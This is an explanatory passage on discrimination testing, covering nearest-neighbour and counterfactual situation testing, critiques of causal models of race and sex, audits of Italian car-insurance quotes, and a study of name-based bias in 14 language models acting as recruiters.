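Certification is much harder when other characteristics can change along with the protected attribute. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested two small networks that predict income from census data. When only the protected attribute could change, they certified 89% of the inputs for one network and 87% for the other. When the other characteristics could also vary by up to 0.10, the figures fell to 22% and 27%.

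This fall is not evidence of discrimination. Any model that approves some people and rejects others has a cutoff like the lender's, with similar people on either side of it. If a man and a woman near the cutoff differ slightly in age as well as sex, the age difference may have changed the decision. To find out, an auditor would have to go back to the attribute flip and change only the person's sex.

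A certificate can also cover one person instead of the whole system. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes FairProof, which lets a company keep its model secret while proving to each client how fairly the model treats people similar to that client. This can help a client challenge a decision, but the company issues the certificates only once the model is in use, so they cannot help a regulator decide whether to approve the model.

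Formal methods are also limited to fairly small models. The largest network that Biswas and Rajan tested had 318 neurons, and Tumlin and colleagues' tool does not yet support attention, which most language models use. Auditors of large language models still have to sample pairs, and a sample with no violations gives them only an upper bound on the violation rate, such as 3/n.

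## Can comparators be found in records of past decisions?

Attribute flips and matched applications both need a decision-maker or a model that will accept new applications. An investigator looking into last year's mortgages or a closed round of research grants has only the records. Luong (cited as Thanh in some later papers), Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, proposed searching those records for people who can stand in for testers. For each complainant, their method finds the k most similar people inside the protected group and the k most similar outside it, then compares the two groups' refusal rates. If those in the protected group were refused much more often, the method flags the complainant as a possible victim of discrimination.

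### Finding the nearest applicants

The computer first has to measure how far apart two people are. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use a distance of the same kind as Luong and colleagues:

1. For a number, such as income, take the absolute difference between the two people and divide it by the range of that attribute in the data.
2. For a category, such as renting or owning a home, count 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't.
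3. Average the results over all the attributes, leaving out the protected attribute and the decision.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns $40,000, has held her job for five years and rents her home. In the bank's records, incomes span a range of $120,000 and times in a job span a range of 30 years.

| Male applicant | Income | Years in job | Home | Distance from the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
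| A | $46,000 | 8 | Rents | (0.05 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.05 |
| B | $100,000 | 5 | Rents | (0.50 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.17 |
| C | $40,000 | 5 | Owns | (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33 |

On this measure, B is a better match than C, although B earns two and a half times as much as the complainant and C differs from her only in owning his home. A single outlier can also change the ranking. If one very rich applicant widened the range of incomes to $1.2 million, B's distance would fall to 0.02, making him a better match than A.

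### Comparing the two neighbourhoods

Now let k be 30, which Álvarez and Ruggieri describe as a common size for situation tests outside computer science. Suppose the bank refused 18 of the 30 nearest women and 9 of the 30 nearest men. The complainant's own refusal does not count. The difference is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and its standard error is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 30] = √0.015 ≈ 0.12

The formula treats the two neighbourhoods as independent samples. McNemar's test does not apply because nobody has paired each woman with a particular man. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.30 − 1.645 × 0.12, or about 0.10. This is above zero, so the difference is statistically significant. It would not satisfy a court that tolerated a difference of up to 0.10, because the limit is 0.098 when calculated without rounding. Álvarez and Ruggieri treat even a significant result as only prima facie evidence.

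The formula fails at the extremes. If the bank refused all 30 women and none of the men, the standard error would be zero and the lower limit would be exactly 1, even though 60 decisions leave some uncertainty. Exact methods for small samples avoid this.

A larger k makes the estimate more precise but the neighbours less similar. With 100 people on each side and the same refusal rates, the lower limit would rise to 0.19, but the hundredth-nearest man may have little in common with the complainant. An analyst can set a maximum distance and discard anyone beyond it, but this leaves fewer people to compare.

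### From flagged people to patterns

Ruggieri and Turini, in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, describe how to find what flagged applicants have in common, drawing on a case study of sex discrimination in decisions on research proposals. The analyst trains a decision tree or a set of rules to tell the flagged women from the others. A rule might pick out younger women who asked for large grants. The analyst ranks the rules by how accurately they identify flagged women and how many they cover, then examines the best few with legal experts and checks them with logistic regression. Ruggieri and Turini prefer simple rules to more accurate ones because lawyers have to understand them.

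Luong and colleagues also used the flags to correct training data. Before training a model on past decisions, they changed the recorded decision for each person flagged, so the complainant's refusal would become an approval. They did this to stop the model from learning the old discrimination, but every false flag puts a wrong decision into the training data. Zhang and Wu (2017) point out in *Anti-discrimination learning* that even a model trained on data without discrimination can discriminate through its own errors.

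### Choosing attributes with a causal graph

The distance above weights all recorded attributes equally, even those irrelevant to the decision. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, to choose which attributes to compare. They match people only on the direct causes of the decision, excluding the protected attribute.

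Zhang and Wu illustrate this with an invented university that rejects a short, light woman who applied for computer science with a score of B. In their graph, only sex, subject and score affect admission directly. The table shows the simple averaged distance between her and each of the four men in their example, first using all four recorded attributes and then using only subject and score.

| Man | Subject | Score | Height | Weight | Decision | Distance, all four | Distance, subject and score |
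|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer science | B | High | High | Admitted | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Computer science | A | Medium | Medium | Admitted | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Computer science | C | High | Medium | Rejected | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Electrical engineering | B | Low | Low | Rejected | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The man nearest to the woman on all four attributes is the fourth, whom the university also rejected, so the comparison does not suggest discrimination. On subject and score alone, the nearest is the first man, who matches her on both and whom the university admitted.

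If the graph is right, the other attributes can be ignored without losing anything, because they can affect the decision only through its direct causes. Zhang and colleagues also weight each difference in an attribute by how much changing that attribute alone would change the chance of admission. Among the computer science applicants in the example, the university admits half of those with an A, half of those with a B and nobody with a C, so the step from A to B gets less weight than the step from B to C.

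This is a clear improvement when the records contain many irrelevant attributes, but someone has to know the causal graph or estimate it from the data. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects several of the variables at once. A causal graph includes whatever influenced the decisions, even if it should not have. If the university favoured tall applicants, height would be a direct cause, and the method would compare short women with short men. It would miss the harm to women, just as a matched pair misses the harm done by a minimum height for warehouse staff. Zhang and Wu present the method as a test for direct discrimination only.

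### Records compared with invented applicants

Unlike sending out testers, searching records doesn't deceive anyone or waste employers' time. It can be used for real complainants, including people seeking promotions or mortgages, for whom it would be hard to invent a convincing tester. It can also examine every past decision at once.

Finding comparators in past decisions requires access to the records, which a rejected applicant like Galina Meister, who had no right to see even one rival's file, could not get. The method therefore suits regulators, and organisations that want to check their own decisions. Even they may lack data on the protected attribute. Ruggieri and Turini note that application forms usually record sex and age but may omit race and religion, which the investigator must then collect, for instance by survey.

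A researcher who sends out CVs assigns the minority name at random, but sex and race are not randomly assigned among the people in a bank's records, so the groups may differ in other ways that affect the decision. Another of Zhang and Wu's invented examples shows what happens when the records omit one of those differences. Among applicants with low test scores, the university admits 20% to computer science and 40% to electrical engineering, whatever their sex. Of the 600 women in this group, 450 applied for computer science, and of the 600 men, 450 applied for electrical engineering. The university therefore admits 25% of the women and 35% of the men. If the records included scores but not subjects, matching applicants by score would show a gap of 10 percentage points, however many records there were, even though there was no discrimination in admissions.

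Even recorded differences can distort the results, because the nearest neighbours are not identical. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) tests measures of this kind on simulated data, including data free of discrimination, where the right answer is known in advance. Álvarez and Ruggieri likewise simulated 5,000 loan applicants and a bank that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. The rule ignores sex, but the women have lower salaries and balances on average. With k at 15, the standard method flagged 55 of the 1,712 women, and the result was statistically significant for 44 of them.

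For those 55 women, the bank had refused an average of 59% of the nearest women and 15% of the nearest men. These rates differ because the bank's formula, applied to the average salary and balance of each set of neighbours, gives about $224,800 for the women and $227,900 for the men, on either side of the cutoff. Álvarez and Ruggieri are interested in indirect discrimination, for which the women's lower salaries may matter, and propose a version that adjusts the comparator for such effects. All 55 flags are false as evidence of direct discrimination. The number of flags rose to 204 when k was 250.

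Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, try to correct for differences within the neighbourhood. They estimate each person's propensity score, which here is the probability that someone with those recorded traits is a woman. They then weight each man by e / (1 − e), where e is his score, so men whose traits are more typical of women count for more.

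In an invented example, a bank-style comparison covers 15 neighbours, of whom 4 of 7 women and 3 of 8 men were refused, a gap of 0.20 in refusal rates. If the five successful men have scores of 0.8 and the three refused men have scores of 0.5, each successful man counts four times and each refused man once. The men's refusal rate falls to 3/23 and the gap grows to 0.44. If the successful men's scores are 0 instead, they drop out of the comparison and the gap becomes −0.43.

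In real data too, Qureshi and colleagues found that the unweighted gap could be wrong in either direction. It often overstated women's disadvantage in American census records, but understated the disadvantage of majority-black communities in crime data. However, the "decisions" were whether a person earned over $50,000 and whether a community had a low rate of violent crime. No single decision-maker determined either outcome, so the experiments show how much the weights matter, but not that anyone discriminated. Weighting also cannot correct for facts missing from the records, and Zhang and Wu warn that it can increase the bias if the analyst includes the wrong attributes.

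Unusual people may have no close neighbours. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that this problem gets worse as the number of attributes grows. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a million profiles, so even a bank with 100,000 records would have no match for most of them. An investigator can write a matching CV for an unusual complainant, but cannot add a suitable comparator to past records. When a neighbourhood contains nobody from one group, Qureshi and colleagues substitute a rate from the whole dataset, but this does not supply a comparator.

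The method also runs a separate test for every complainant. If a bank that does not discriminate refused 1,000 women, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 50 by chance. Similar women share many neighbours, so the false alarms would tend to cluster, and a decision tree could pick out a cluster that looks like a pattern of discrimination. Álvarez and Ruggieri divide the 5% by the number of protected attributes when they test one person on several grounds. Dividing it by 1,000 complainants would guard against false alarms across the whole bank, but with 30 neighbours on each side, only gaps of roughly 45 points or more would be significant. Controlling the false discovery rate, as Kline and colleagues did for large firms, would be less strict, though the overlap between neighbourhoods complicates the calculation.

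### A rough check of individual fairness

The neighbourhood comparison resembles individual fairness because both ask whether people who are close together receive similar treatment. Suppose the distance is an accepted similarity metric and the bank satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Each neighbour's chance of refusal can then differ from the complainant's by no more than that neighbour's distance from her. If the 30 women are 0.03 away on average and the 30 men 0.05, the expected gap between the two neighbourhoods can be at most

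0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08

The bank in the example had a gap of 0.30 with a lower limit of 0.098, so its decisions would be evidence of a violation. If the average distances were 0.10 and 0.15, individual fairness would allow a gap of up to 0.25, and the same decisions would not be enough to show a violation.

The comparison can also find a violation of individual fairness where there is no direct discrimination. The 55 false alarms occurred because the bank's $225,000 cutoff, like the lender's cutoff at a credit score of 700, separates people with almost the same finances. But the method never compares two women with each other, so it could miss a bank that treated similar women erratically if the bank treated similar men just as erratically.

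Choosing the neighbours requires only a ranking of people by their similarity to the complainant, while checking the Lipschitz condition requires knowing how similar they are. A human arbiter who could say only which of two people was more like a third could therefore help choose the neighbours, but could not say how large a gap in treatment was acceptable.

The order of the neighbours can decide a case, as it did for the woman who applied for computer science. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) calls the need for a distance function a drawback of individual fairness and describes a method by Lenders and Calders that learns the weight of each attribute from data. The analyst then doesn't have to choose the weights, but weights learned from past decisions may reflect a prejudiced decision-maker's priorities. Someone who wants a particular result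 could also try several distances and report only the one that best supports it. An investigator should therefore justify the attributes and fix their weights before looking at the complainant's result, then report how the result changes under other reasonable distances and values of k.

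## Should the comparator differ only in group membership?

Matched applications and neighbour searches usually compare the complainant with someone from another group who has the same record. The computer scientist Judea Pearl found legal support for this comparison in a US employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (recounted in Phenomenal World, 2019). The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Critics doubt that everything else could have been the same, because race and sex affect the schooling, work and income that make up a person's record.

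### Can anyone change race alone?

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) is the best-known statement of this objection. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a black comedian, makes himself up as a white man. A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such a comparison can reveal discrimination, but she rejects the usual explanation that it measures a "treatment effect of race", the difference that race alone makes to otherwise identical people.

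On her view, slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs turned certain physical differences into social categories that still influence where Americans live and study. Race is therefore not a physical trait that people have in addition to their education and work history. Asking how a black applicant would have fared as a white person with the same record means imagining a life in which race made no difference before the application.

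The same credential can also mean different things, as when employers value a diploma less because they think black applicants went to worse schools. A researcher could say that both applicants attended a mostly white school, but a black graduate of that school is unusual, and the employer may read something into that. In Kohler-Hausmann's example for sex, a man and a woman apply with the same CV and wear the same skirt, but few employers will consider their identical clothing equivalent.

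Her last objection concerns what makes discrimination wrong. If a researcher could remove everything that race has come to mean, the employer would be reacting only to skin colour, as someone might dislike freckles. That would be irrational, but no legislature has banned discrimination against people with freckles, because they have not been held back as a group in housing, education and work. A test that isolated race from its social consequences would therefore remove the reason for forbidding racial discrimination.

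Kohler-Hausmann still thinks that matched pairs provide evidence of discrimination because, in her view, most people already agree that applicants with the matched credentials deserve the same response whatever their race. Her argument therefore does not invalidate the experiments' results, but it means that investigators have to defend their choice of credentials on moral grounds, in addition to defending their statistics.

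### Testing the response to a signal

Defenders of matched pairs usually argue that they change the employer's perception and nothing about the applicant's life. In the version Kohler-Hausmann discusses, James Greiner and Donald Rubin treat the experiment as starting when the decision-maker first perceives a person's race. Any effects race had on the person before then stay fixed. This is even easier with an invented applicant, who has no earlier life to reconstruct.

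Using a comparator who differs only in group membership fits the law on direct discrimination well. A landlord controls how he answers two similar e-mails from people with different names, even though he did not create segregated schools. People using the test also don't have to explain why race matters more than freckles, because the legislature has already decided which traits are protected.

The defence doesn't cover every decision. Kohler-Hausmann points out that a police department deciding where to send patrols already knows the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, so there is no moment before it perceives race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes another response, from Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who treat race as a bundle of components. A researcher can vary some of these, such as a name or a dialect, but not the whole bundle. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the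 other components would keep the same meaning when one changed.

A later article by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), asks what a decision-maker perceives on seeing a black name. Besides assumptions about class, such names prompted assumptions about criminal records in studies the article cites. In another cited study, people were more likely to see a push as violent if a black person did it. Researchers often try to remove such assumptions by stating the missing facts.

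Suppose prosecutors charge 62% of suspects with black names and 50% of those with white names when the file has no information about previous convictions. When the file shows that the suspect has none, they charge 45% and 40%, so the gap falls from 12 points to 5. A researcher who calls only the 5 points the effect of race leaves out the effect of assumptions about previous convictions that the name itself prompted. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to explain which reactions to race they count as discrimination and why, but they don't conclude that testing is impossible.

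Both gaps are informative about direct discrimination. The first shows how prosecutors treat suspects whose records they do not know, and the second shows how they treat suspects whose records they know. Neither depends on race being separable from the traits associated with it. The critics' argument is a stronger objection when a test finds no gap, because race or sex may already have affected the records that the researcher made equal.

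### Clara, Mike and Vincent

Álvarez and Ruggieri accept much of this criticism but respond by changing the comparator. In *Mutatis Mutandis* they distinguish a *ceteris paribus* comparator, with all else equal, from a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, with the necessary adjustments made. In their tenure example, the university refused tenure to Clara, a mother with 12 papers. Her *ceteris paribus* comparator is Mike, who was also refused with 12 papers, and her *mutatis mutandis* comparator is Vincent, who got tenure with 18.

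Mike is the all-else-equal comparator. The university refused him too, which suggests that it did not discriminate. Vincent is the adjusted comparator. He represents the career Clara might have had without the extra childcare, and his success supports her claim.

Formally, the all-else-equal comparator belongs to the other group and lies within a small distance ε of the complainant:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

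Here x and x′ are the two people's records, without the protected attribute. The adjusted comparator instead lies within ε of an adjusted version of the complainant's record:

d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ ε

The function g takes the complainant's record x and group a and returns the record she would have had in the other group. Given Clara's 12 papers, g returns 18. If group membership had no effect on the record, g would return it unchanged and the two comparators would be the same.

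The choice between Mike and Vincent depends on the size of the adjustment. If Clara published only two fewer papers because of motherhood, her comparator would have 14, and it is unclear from the example whether the university would give tenure to a man with 14.

Álvarez and Ruggieri do not claim that the adjusted comparator is always better. When an orchestra auditions musicians behind a screen, the judges hear only the playing, so an all-else-equal comparison may be enough. But CVs with the names removed still contain details, such as schools and extracurricular activities, that may reflect race or sex.

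Adjustments can also be partial. A university might correct for time someone lost to childcare but not for the subject they chose. Path-specific methods make partial adjustments by tracing each route from the protected attribute to the decision and removing only the effects that someone has judged unfair. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) notes that these methods assume the causal graph is known.

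### Calculating the adjusted record

Álvarez and Ruggieri calculate the adjustment with a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how some variables produce others. Each equation has the form

Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Uⱼ)

The parents of Xⱼ are the variables that directly cause it. Uⱼ stands for everything else that affects Xⱼ, such as talent or luck, which the data do not include.

Their main real-world example uses the records of 21,790 applicants to American law schools. The model has one equation for undergraduate grades, on a scale up to 4, and one for the law-school admission test, the LSAT, which then had a maximum of 48:

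Grades = 3.21 − 0.22R + 0.13G + U₁

LSAT = 37.8 − 4.64R − 0.61G + U₂

R is 1 for a non-white applicant and 0 for a white one, and G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Suppose a non-white man has grades of 3.6 and an LSAT score of 43. Three steps give the record that the model assigns to him as a white man:

1. **Abduction** works out his unrecorded factors from his actual record. The equations predict grades of 2.99 and an LSAT score of 33.16 for a non-white man, so U₁ is 0.61 and U₂ is 9.84.
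2. **Action** changes R from 1 to 0.
3. **Prediction** puts the same U₁ and U₂ back into the equations. His grades become 3.21 + 0.61 = 3.82 and his LSAT score becomes 37.8 + 9.84 = 47.64.

Álvarez and Ruggieri invented an admission rule based on the typical requirements of a top law school. The school admits anyone whose score, 0.6 times grades plus 0.4 times LSAT, exceeds 20.8. The man's actual record scores 19.4, so the school rejects him. His adjusted record scores 21.3, so the school would have admitted him with it.

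The rule therefore violates counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would stay the same when the protected attribute and everything it affects change together. For a system that may use chance, the probability of each outcome has to stay the same:

P(Ŷ with A set to a | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | x, a)

Ŷ is the decision, A is the protected attribute, and x and a are the person's actual record and group. The admission rule ignores race and sex, so it would pass every attribute flip. It fails the counterfactual test because the model also changes the man's grades and test score.

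### Counterfactual situation testing

Álvarez and Ruggieri combine this calculation with the search for neighbours in past decisions. For a female complainant, counterfactual situation testing uses the same k women as the standard method, but it chooses the k men nearest to her adjusted record as a man. It then compares the two groups' refusal rates as before.

They first tried it on the simulated loan applicants from their test of the standard method. The bank approves applicants whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. They had designed the data so that being female reduces salary by $15,000 on average and account balance by about $5,700, partly because lower pay means lower savings. Together, these reductions lower a woman's total under the bank's formula by an average of $43,500.

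With k at 15, the adjusted method flagged 288 of the 1,712 women, 272 of them with statistically significant results. The standard method flagged 55, and all of these were among the 288. For the 233 women whom only the adjusted method flagged, the average neighbours looked like this:

| Neighbours | Salary | Balance | Total under the bank's formula | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women near the complainant | $86,300 | $24,700 | $210,000 | 92% |
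| Men near the complainant | $85,900 | $24,800 | $209,900 | 99% |
| Men near her adjusted record | $96,900 | $28,700 | $240,300 | 5% |

The standard method compares the first two rows, where people have almost the same finances and the bank refuses nearly all of them. The adjusted method compares the first row with the third, where people are well above the cutoff.

The adjustment does not always change the decision. One applicant in the paper earns $35,000. Her adjusted record has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852, which comes to $120,056 under the formula, so the bank would also refuse her if she were a man.

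In the law-school data the results depended heavily on the protected attribute.

| Attribute | k | Flagged by the standard method | Flagged by the adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 25 | 40 | 296 |
| Race | 50 | 61 | 337 |
| Sex | 25 | 117 | 106 |
| Sex | 50 | 229 | 253 |

In the equations, changing a non-white applicant to white adds 0.22 to grades and 4.64 to the LSAT score, which raises the admission total by about 2 points. Changing a woman to a man lowers grades by 0.13 and raises the LSAT score by 0.61, which raises the total by only 0.17. The two methods therefore choose very different comparators for race but similar ones for sex, and for sex the adjusted method sometimes flags fewer people.

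Álvarez and Ruggieri also looked at non-white women. Legal scholars have warned that a claimant who must prove race and sex discrimination separately may fail even if she suffers discrimination as a non-white woman. With k at 15, only 8 non-white women were flagged in both separate tests, while a single test for the combined group flagged 130. For the 122 women flagged by the combined test but not by both separate tests, the average refusal rates were nearly equal in the test for sex, at 96% and 94%, but were 93% and 23% in the test for race. These results illustrate how much a claimant can lose by having to prove both grounds. They are weaker evidence of a disadvantage specific to non-white women, since a claim based on race alone would typically have had strong support.

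### When a counterfactually fair decision is flagged

Counterfactual fairness compares one person with one adjusted record, while counterfactual situation testing compares two neighbourhoods. The two tests can disagree near a cutoff. Suppose a woman's total under the bank's formula is $180,000 and her adjusted total is $223,000. Both are below the bank's $225,000 cutoff, so it would refuse both, and its decision is counterfactually fair. But some of the men nearest to her adjusted record will be just above the cutoff. If the bank approved 7 of those 15 men and none of the 15 women nearest to her, the refusal rates are 53% and 100%, and counterfactual situation testing flags her.

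Álvarez and Ruggieri regard this as an advantage, because one comparison may not be representative. To compare the two approaches, they ran a version of their method that includes the complainant and her adjusted record in their respective neighbourhoods. In the loan data, the bank refused 376 women but would have approved their adjusted records, which violates counterfactual fairness. The neighbourhood version flagged all 376 women and 44 others.

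The 44 women differ from the woman in the example. According to the published averages, the bank approved every man in their comparison groups and each of the women's own adjusted records. Since its decisions about these women were counterfactually fair, it must have approved them too. The method flagged them because the bank had refused some women with similar records.

The method can flag women who were granted a loan, because it tests every woman in the data, whatever the bank decided about her. These flags could help a regulator find a range of incomes in which women do badly, but an investigator looking for complainants should leave them out because these women were not denied a loan.

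### Are the extra flags correct?

Flagging more cases does not mean the adjusted method is more accurate. In the loan simulation, Álvarez and Ruggieri knew the effect of sex on salary because they had written it into the data. But the bank's formula ignored sex, so none of the flags is evidence of direct discrimination. Whether the extra 233 women have a claim depends on whether the bank ought to make up for their lower salaries, and the simulation cannot show that.

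With real data, the adjustment is uncertain. If both race coefficients in the law-school model were zero, each applicant's adjusted record would match the actual one and the two methods would agree. The increase from 61 flags to 337 therefore comes entirely from the assumed effects of race.

Álvarez and Ruggieri estimated those effects by ordinary regression. The figure of 4.64 is the average difference in LSAT scores between white and non-white applicants of the same sex. It equals the effect of race only if no unrecorded factor distorts the comparison. That is doubtful, because white and non-white applicants may differ in how they decided to apply to law school.

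The model also adds the same 4.64 points to every non-white applicant's score, whether they grew up rich or poor. A non-white applicant who scored 45 would have an adjusted score of 49.64, above the maximum of 48.

Álvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that there is no neutral way to verify such a model, and suggest that the people involved in a dispute agree on one. An accused bank has little reason to agree to a model that makes its decisions look worse. They also admit that looking for indirect discrimination where the model already assumes a disadvantage can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They answer that a flag does not settle the case, because the bank can still justify its use of income.

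Investigators can at least report how the number of flags changes when they halve or double the assumed effects. If someone remains flagged under every model that either side considers plausible, the result depends much less on the investigator's choice of model.

### The objection to the causal model itself

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that better estimates would not solve the problem. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women had tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Pearl's diagram of the case has an arrow from sex directly to admission and a second path through the choice of department. He treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination.

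The diagram requires modularity, the assumption that someone could change one arrow and leave the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption for sex. They think the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what being a man means in society, so it cannot be a separate effect of being male. They compare sex to religion. Attending Mass is part of what makes the religion Catholicism, rather than an effect of Catholicism. If every Catholic went to a synagogue on Saturday instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

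If they are right, no equation can determine what would have happened to Clara as a man, because it would have to separate her sex from the expectations that partly define it. Álvarez and Ruggieri reply that critics overlook how these models change the rest of the record along with the protected attribute, which they see as an advantage. This answers the complaint that a matched pair changes only race, but not the objection to modularity, since the model still treats race as a separate cause with measurable effects. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that using structural causal models to study racial discrimination has had both defenders and critics.

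The calculation can be useful even to someone who accepts the objection. Adding 4.64 points to an LSAT score and checking whether the decision changes is simple arithmetic. The critics dispute the claim that the result describes the life the applicant would have had. An investigator could instead present it as the outcome under a proposed correction for disadvantage and defend the size of that correction directly.

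### Formal and substantive equality

The two comparators correspond roughly to two ideas of equality. Formal equality requires a decision-maker to treat people with the same record in the same way, so Mike is the right comparator. Substantive equality also takes account of the unequal conditions in which people built their records, which is the argument for using Vincent. *Mutatis Mutandis* cites Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who argue that EU equality law aims at substantive equality. The paper suggests that this is less true of US law.

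The choice of comparator also determines who must make up for past disadvantage. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, an employer is responsible only for its own response to an applicant. With an adjusted comparator, the employer may also have to make up for disadvantage caused by schools, families or earlier employers. That is a reasonable aim for public policy, but it is harder to justify accusing one employer of discrimination for not doing so, especially if the employer could not have known how much disadvantage a particular applicant had suffered.

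The law on indirect discrimination offers a compromise. Clara can challenge the rule that counts only publications, and the university can defend it as a proportionate way to choose good researchers. Her lawyers could use Vincent to show how the rule harms mothers without claiming that the university treated her worse than Mike. If the university lost, it could give all academics who take parental leave more time before the tenure decision, and then apply the same standard to Clara, Mike and Vincent. It would not have to calculate how many papers each mother might have written.

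## What happens when matched applications are sent to a machine?

With software, an investigator can submit the same CV twice and change only the name, so neither version can be stronger by accident. If each request starts a new session, the software does not retain the first version when it processes the second. The investigator can also control all of the software's input.

Such tests are cheap and fast. Young and Matthews (2026) spent $14.68 and two days collecting about 37,000 answers from commercial language-model services for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* The experiment on 108 large American firms took a year and a half to send a little over twice as many applications.

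### Car-insurance quotes in Italy

Companies that sell through a website are harder to test, but two teams have done it with Italian car insurers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers cannot use a customer's sex to set premiums, and in 2014 Italy's insurance regulator asked companies to stop taking country of birth into account. Drivers can hardly check whether insurers comply. A driver quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* says the insurer's system already has his personal details, linked to his tax code, so he cannot see what someone born elsewhere would pay.

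Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, collected 19,608 quotes from nine insurers through a popular price-comparison website in July 2020. They used 180 combinations of age, city of residence, car, mileage and claims history. For each combination, they requested quotes in random order for 12 drivers who differed only in sex and birthplace, making 2,160 driver profiles in total. They planned to repeat the first request at the end of each set as a control, but because of a design error they did so for only 71 combinations. These repeats showed how much prices changed for reasons unrelated to the driver's profile, such as a price update.

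Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 requests. They replaced the foreign birthplaces with Morocco and China, and added education, occupation and marital status. The website blocked their automated requests, so they made some by hand.

The table gives the median difference in yearly price between drivers who were otherwise identical.

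| Comparison | Date | Cheapest quote | Average of the five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Naples, not Milan | 2020 | €27 more | €53 more |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | 2024 | €29 more | €113 more |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | 2020 | €17 more | €39 more |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | 2020 | €57 more | €84 more |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | 2020 | €56 more | €78 more |
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | 2024 | €125 more | €252 more |
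| Born in China, not Milan | 2024 | €103 more | €128 more |
| Woman, not man | 2020 and 2024 | no difference | no difference |

Random price changes cannot explain the gaps for birthplace. In 2024, quotes differed by no more than €5 for 98% of control pairs, but for almost none of the pairs comparing a driver born in Morocco with one born in Milan. The insurers can hardly have based the surcharge for drivers born in Laos on experience either, since only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy. Four of the nine insurers in the first audit showed no sign of using sex or birthplace, which weakens any argument that insurers need to use them. Fabris and colleagues found the same kind of influence on one insurer's own website, so the comparison site was not the only cause.

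The result for sex is a real example of violations that cancel out. In 2020, only 39% of male–female pairs were within €5 of each other on the average of the five cheapest quotes, compared with 89% of control pairs. In the middle 90% of male–female pairs, the difference ranged from €173 less for the woman to €187 more. Because the median difference was zero, an auditor who looked only at the median would have concluded that the insurers obeyed the ruling.

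Some of these differences arose because an insurer was missing from one applicant's results. In the 5% of pairs where the man's cheapest quote was lower than the woman's by the largest amounts, the insurer that gave him that quote did not appear in her results 84% of the time. Technical faults may explain part of this, since 17% of identical requests also returned different numbers of quotes.

Neither audit measures everything that a driver born in Naples pays. In 2024, the average of the five cheapest quotes was a median of €278 higher for someone living in Naples than for someone living in Milan, a larger gap than for any birthplace. Insurers are allowed to consider where a driver lives, and a test that changes only the birthplace does not measure the effect of address. The two audits used different profiles and found different companies, so they cannot show whether discrimination grew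 between 2020 and 2024.

### Fourteen language models as recruiters

A language model takes an instruction and an application as free text and writes an answer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the design of the large-firm experiment to 14 such models, released by eight developers between May 2023 and April 2026. The study used 6,006 real American job advertisements and four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively white in one and distinctively Black in the other. Each model was instructed to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer the candidate a telephone interview.

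The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Its answer was yes for only the white candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443, a split far too uneven to be chance. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

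The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Gao and colleagues compared results by sex for 12 of the later models, and ten favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

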